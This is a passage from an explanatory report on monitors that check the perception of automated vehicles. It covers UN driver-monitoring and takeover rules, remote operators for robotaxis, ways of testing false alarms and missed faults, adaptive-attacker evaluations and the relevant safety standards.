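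Later proposals would let drivers do less while the system watches them more closely. In January 2026, a UN working group endorsed rules under which cars could overtake without the driver's confirmation and, on motorways, drivers could have their hands off the wheel. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety and considers the change risky, describes the rules in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, record that Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but worried that such systems would come too close to automated driving. The group sent the draft to a vote in June 2026.

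A separate proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), would allow systems to omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. This would reduce nuisance alarms, but more drivers would have their hands off the wheel when a real warning comes. It would therefore be more important for cameras inside the car to detect whether the driver is watching the road.

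UN Regulation No 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, sets times for takeover requests. A request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and it must escalate within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. In a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

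Ten seconds is far more than the average driver needs, though the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have missed the deadline by a wide margin. At 130 km/h, the car must drive itself for 361 metres in that time. If the takeover request came from a physical consistency monitor, the car covers that distance using perception that the monitor has just flagged as doubtful. It can do so safely only if the remaining sensors are good enough to follow the lane and detect obstacles. If they are not, the monitor should treat the discrepancy as a severe failure and skip the ten-second wait.

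The UN has approved a broader regulation for automated driving systems, but it is not yet in force. It would require such systems to drive at least as well as a competent human and to record safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026). UN News reported in June that the regulation would probably take effect in about a month, but the official notification gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

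A parallel text is being drafted under a different treaty, which includes the United States. The draft sets requirements for safe interaction between the system and its user, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that once the text is adopted, each country starts its own process to bring all or part of it into national law. An American carmaker therefore does not have to follow it yet.

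### When nobody is at the wheel

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it sends questions to a remote operator. In most such services, the operator gives advice and the car continues to drive. Under European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, the remote operator may likewise help with a decision but does not drive. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed clarification of the new UN text, similarly describes remote intervention as support for tactical decisions while the system performs the whole driving task.

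The UN text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, which proposes separate definitions for remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. These roles need different warnings. Someone who monitors a fleet needs an alarm that picks out one car among hundreds, while someone who assists a single car needs a specific question and the images to answer it.

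A remote operator starts with less knowledge of the scene than a driver who looks up from a phone, because the operator has seen none of the trip. Sending a request over a mobile network, finding a free operator and giving them a chance to understand the scene all take time, so the car must slow down or stop safely before it sends the request. The request should contain a question that a person can answer from a picture, such as whether the object ahead is a real vehicle or an image on a billboard. People are better at judging this than at estimating distances from video.

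The operator should see the raw camera image as well as the scene the software has built. If the discrepancy arose because the lidar detected an object that isn't there, the camera image will show an empty road, while the software's scene will show the object as a solid box. In thick fog, or if an attacker has altered the camera's data, the operator can see no better than the car and may confirm its mistake.

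Remote help also becomes scarce when many cars need it at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request an hour, and an operator takes 30 seconds to answer each one. On average, about eight operators are busy. If a citywide event raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, the fleet needs more than 80 operators.

This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The outage caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion. Snow, a satellite-navigation attack or a faulty software update could cause a similar surge if a consistency monitor asks for help with every discrepancy, so the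 fleet needs a safe default for cars that receive no answer.

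## Testing the monitor before and during use

A development team needs several kinds of test, and it makes sense to start with the cheap and harmless ones. Testing a single car would not have revealed the surge of help requests during the San Francisco power cut. Other problems appear only when the monitor controls real brakes, or only after thousands of hours of uneventful driving.

### From recordings to the road

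Replaying recordings of ordinary driving gives an early count of false alarms per hour. The team runs the recorded sensor data through the perception software and the monitor, then has someone examine each alarm, because the recordings also contain real perception errors and an alarm over one of those is correct. The team can repeat the replay after every software change, but the recording doesn't change in response to an alarm, so the recorded car drives on even if the alarm would have made it brake. The team also learns little about missed errors, because nobody knows how many errors the recordings contain.

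The recordings themselves need checking. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 64 percent of their training images fell within the approach angles and distances they intended the system for. When they divided the data, they also kept all images of each runway in the same set, because near-identical images in both the training and validation sets would have inflated the results. For a car, the team should keep whole trips, and preferably whole streets, out of the data used to set the threshold.

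To measure how many faults the monitor misses, the team adds known faults to fault-free recordings, for example by freezing the speed reading, delaying the lidar or inserting a ghost object. Because the team knows when each fault starts, it can also measure how long the monitor takes to detect it. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing the monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor that detects one may miss another. These threats include faulty sensors, bad weather, attacks, objects that the model never learned, and familiar objects that look different, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images were taken in summer.

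The faults should also vary in strength. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of image corruption at three strengths to 2,212 test images. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so a monitor that checked only those could not have detected any of the corruptions. However, testers can inject only faults that someone has thought of, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor will detect others.

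A simulator can include the planner, so that an alarm changes the car's path and the car's new position changes what its sensors report. Ferreira and colleagues describe running the same scenarios with and without the monitor, which shows the dangerous behaviour it prevented and any unnecessary interventions. A simulator can also repeat a near-collision thousands of times without risk. But false alarm rates measured with simulated sensor noise are unreliable, and simulated drivers may not react to sudden braking as people do.

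Closed-road trials add real brakes, real sensor noise and the car's own computer, with foam dummies in place of people. These trials can reveal delays that the simulator left out, but they are slow and expensive, so testers run few of them. Thirty successful stops in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent.

The monitor can then run silently in ordinary cars, where it records the alarms it would have raised but cannot affect the driving. This gives the best estimate of false alarms per hour and may turn up faults that nobody thought to inject. To find misses, the team also has to examine driving that raised no alarm, such as moments when the driver braked hard and a random sample of uneventful driving. Silent running can't show how passengers or the traffic behind would have reacted to the car's response, so the team should start with a mild response, such as easing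 off the accelerator, when it connects the monitor to the controls.

### How many hours a claim needs

Suppose a team claims that its monitor raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 hours. If false alarms come independently and the true average interval is M hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−T/M).

If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, averaging one every M hours, the probability of seeing none in T fault-free hours is e^(−T/M). This probability falls to 5 percent when T = M ln 20, or about 3M. To claim with 95 percent confidence that false alarms average no more than one per 1,000 hours, the team therefore needs about 3,000 fault-free hours without an alarm. It needs more hours if any alarms occur.

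| False alarms during the test | Hours needed to claim one per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The team has to decide how long the test will run before it starts. Otherwise it could keep driving after a bad start and stop as soon as the results looked good. The test hours must also be separate from the roughly 1,000 hours that conformal calibration needs to set such a threshold.

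A monitor that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. If its true interval is 1,000 hours, it has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 hours without an alarm, compared with 74 percent for a monitor whose true interval is 10,000 hours. Engineers therefore need a monitor that is much better than the target, or a longer test that allows a few alarms.

A fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day collects 3,000 hours in three days. If the cars drive only in Phoenix and the weather stays dry, the result supports a claim only about dry weather in Phoenix. The same fleet would need 300 days to support a claim of one unnecessary emergency stop per 100,000 hours, and a software change during that time could invalidate the earlier hours.

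By the same arithmetic, a monitor that detects all of 300 independent injected faults probably has a true miss rate below 1 percent for faults of that kind.

### Why detector accuracy is not enough

A detection rate counts every error equally, but errors differ in the harm they cause. A car that reads a speed limit of 30 as 20 drives too slowly, while one that reads a stop sign as a speed limit may drive into crossing traffic. The effect of an alarm also depends on how the car responds.

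Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore compare the whole system with and without the monitor. They use three measures, each averaged over the test scenarios:

- **Safety gain** is the safety with the monitor minus the safety without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety that perfect perception would give minus the safety with the monitor.
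- **Availability cost** is the progress on the task without the monitor minus the progress with it.

For example, suppose a team simulates 1,000 trips. Without the monitor, 40 end in a collision and 960 reach their destination. With it, 15 end in a collision, 85 end in an unnecessary stop and 900 reach their destination. Perfect perception would have prevented every collision.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
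|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | (40 − 15) / 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Residual hazard | (15 − 0) / 1,000 | 0.015 |
| Availability cost | (960 − 900) / 1,000 | 0.060 |

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.040, the collision rate without the monitor. The monitor may have caused some of the 15 remaining collisions, for instance by braking in front of a lorry, and a detection rate would not include those.

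Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a driving simulator where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor raised an alarm if the image lost contrast or if a box suddenly appeared in front of the car, and any alarm stopped the car. The team ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels. They also tested a monitor for a drone that has lost its position and is looking for a safe place to land. They scored each monitor first on perception errors and then on the outcome for the vehicle.

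| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: errors in individual frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car: accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone: unsafe landing places rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not used |
| Drone: safety of the place chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not used |

The car's monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard when measured frame by frame, with little loss. It prevented about half of the accidents but reduced driving time by 80 percent, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Letting the car continue after a further check would have preserved more driving time. The accident figures are based on about eight collisions, of which the monitor prevented about four, so the true share of collisions prevented could be anywhere from 16 to 84 percent.

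The drone's monitor did worse on the second score because rejecting a good landing place can itself be dangerous. If no candidate remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. In some images, the outcome was less safe with the monitor than without it.

### Errors that fade or grow on the way to the controls

An injected error can also disappear before it affects the car. Zhang and colleagues identify sensor fusion as a major obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, because an object missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. Yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that fuses sensors.

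Ordinary software can have the same effect. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, and Kalman filters correct brief errors. Baidu's Apollo smooths trajectories before it predicts them and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. Zhang and colleagues point out that one published attack relies on a false prediction for a parked car, which Apollo would not produce. A test that connects a detector directly to a predictor can therefore exaggerate the danger.

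Other errors can grow, as when the predictor turns a small but persistent error in an object's position into a large one. Errors in the self-driving car's estimate of its own position spread further, because detection, prediction and planning all depend on it. In one example that Zhang and colleagues constructed from real driving data, a position error of less than a metre made the predictor forecast that another car would accelerate towards the self-driving car. In another, half a second of wrong labels made the tracker discard a car's history, much as Uber's software did in Tempe.

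The review traces most of these effects by expert judgement, and its own experiments are single demonstrations. This evidence is still a good reason to record the effect of each injected error at the detector, the planner and the wheels. The monitor should raise an alarm when a small error makes the car brake, even if the detector's accuracy barely changes, but missing an error that never changes the car's path does no harm.

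### Testing against an attacker who knows the monitor

An adaptive attacker would tailor an attack to the monitor, so the test team has to do the same and measure how much harm an undetected attack can do, as Urbina and colleagues did for industrial plants. The team specifies which sensors the attacker can falsify, then searches for the most harmful false data that raises no alarm. The search may miss a more damaging attack, so its result is only a lower bound on the worst-case harm. The team has to repeat the search whenever the monitor changes.

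Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, ran this kind of test on Melbourne's pedestrian counters. Their model uses hourly counts from 58 devices to estimate how many people walk along every street in the network, although the devices cover only about 1 percent of street segments. The physical check is that people do not appear or vanish at a junction:

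people arriving − people leaving = net flow into buildings, stations and car parks.

The model learns a limit for the right-hand side. Without this limit, it could account for any false count by assuming that a crowd had walked into a shop. The monitor combines the usual residual between predicted and reported counts with a second residual that measures violations of this balance.

To compare detectors fairly, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues adjusted each detector's threshold until it gave false alarms in 1.1 percent of hours, or about one every four days. Common rules of thumb would not have given comparable results, since a threshold of three standard deviations gave false alarms in 4.7 percent of hours and one of five standard deviations in 0.6 percent.

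When the simulated attacker controlled one device, the worst undetected attack misplaced 9.4 percent of the city's pedestrian traffic. With the conservation check, this fell to 4.3 percent. When the attacker controlled 20 devices, about a third of the total, the check reduced the figure from 62.8 percent to about 51 percent. With that many devices, the attacker can invent a stream of people that enters and leaves each junction in nearly the right numbers, so the false counts are consistent with one another.

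The team also replaced the street network with one that simply linked nearby places. With five devices compromised, the check reduced the worst-case damage by 39 percent with the real network but only 9 percent with the artificial one. It still detected simpler attacks almost as well. The protection against the adaptive attacker therefore came mainly from the real street layout, which people have to follow, rather than from the tendency of nearby counters to show similar numbers.

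These figures come from one city and one search method, and Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues expect a stronger attack to reduce the benefit. A vehicle also has far more sensor data per object than a city has per street.

The study also shows that point adjustment, a popular score, can hide the difference between detectors. It treats a whole attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any moment during it. Suppose an attack lasts 100 hours and a detector raises alarms at random in 1.1 percent of hours. The detector has a 67 percent chance of raising at least one alarm during the attack, and so of being credited with detecting all 100 hours. The table compares point adjustment with a score that gives more credit to alarms closer in time to the attack. Both scores run from 0 to 1. In these tests, the attacker knew each detector.

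| Detector | Point-adjusted score | Score for closeness in time |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| CATCH, a learned detector from 2025 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Melbourne model without conservation | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Melbourne model with conservation | 0.96 | 0.57 |

In the median run, only the monitor with the conservation check detected the attack, and it took 64 hours, even though all four monitors look excellent on the commonly used score.

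### What the standards ask

Car makers already had a standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, when they began to use learned perception. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, for example when a detector mistakes a picture of a car on a billboard for a real one. Manufacturers that follow it identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test known and unknown scenarios, and keep watching for new problems after the cars are sold.

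UL, a product-safety company, explains that ISO/PAS 8800 applies both approaches to AI. The specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related AI systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out several requirements that affect a monitor. Manufacturers must specify what the AI system needs to stay safe in operation, plan measures against weaknesses that appear only after deployment, and assess how differences between the development computer and the car's computer could affect safety. The last requirement matters for monitors that researchers have timed only on a server, such as PhySense.

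Hawkins works through an example for a stop-sign detector. The safety analysis derives requirements for single frames from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of frames and avoid false detections in more than 99 percent of frames without one. At ten frames per second, a 1 percent error rate would still mean a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The requirement is reasonable only because a later component combines evidence from several frames before the car acts. Engineers could derive a monitor's false alarm rate in the same way, starting from the number of unnecessary stops they consider acceptable.

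UL 4600 applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, and it requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The previous edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking. A usable claim in a safety case would be that the monitor causes at most one unnecessary hard stop per 1,000 hours on dry urban roads, with 3,000 hours of silent running as evidence. Claiming only that the monitor is reliable would be too vague.

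None of these documents prescribes a physical consistency monitor or sets a false alarm rate for one, so the manufacturer has to choose the rate and justify it.

### When to recalibrate

Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor tested with one perception model in one set of conditions may perform differently with another model or in other conditions. DIN, the German standards institute, lists flawed updates, worn sensors, and changes in lighting, season or population among the reasons an AI system can get worse in use. Each kind of change affects different parts of the monitor.

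| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or moved sensor | Noise levels, mounting angle, delay | Noise measurements, injected faults, track trials |
| Retrained perception model | Typical errors and jitter in the boxes | Replay, threshold setting, simulation |
| New region or season | What counts as normal traffic or weather | Silent running, threshold setting |
| New planner or response | The effect of an alarm on the car | Simulation, track trials |

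Learned patterns of movement and allowances for measurement error may vary from place to place, though the physical limits rarely do. PercepGuard, for example, learned its patterns from American videos.

Retraining is probably the most frequent of these changes. If the team kept the raw sensor data, it can replay its archive through the new model. If it stored only the old model's lists of objects, it has to collect new recordings. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that learns readable rules about the conditions in which perception fails, such as weather, street type and image contrast, and can update those rules when the perception model is retrained. In tests on recorded driving, it improved safety more than earlier monitors while preserving availability. ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 treats retraining as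 more than a software update, with a section on re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested a detector on a change that came without notice by replaying pedestrian counts from the pandemic period in Melbourne, when counts fell to about a tenth of normal although nobody had attacked the counters. With a fixed threshold of five standard deviations, the detector flagged 83 percent of hours in the first month and never recovered. With a threshold that adjusted to the recent false alarm rate, it still flagged 42 percent of hours in that month but recovered after 19 days.

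A car fleet could use a self-adjusting threshold in the same way, but the team should limit how far the threshold can move before an engineer has to approve the change. Otherwise, if a sensor slowly wears out or an attacker gradually increases a false signal, the threshold may adjust until the monitor accepts the bad data as normal.
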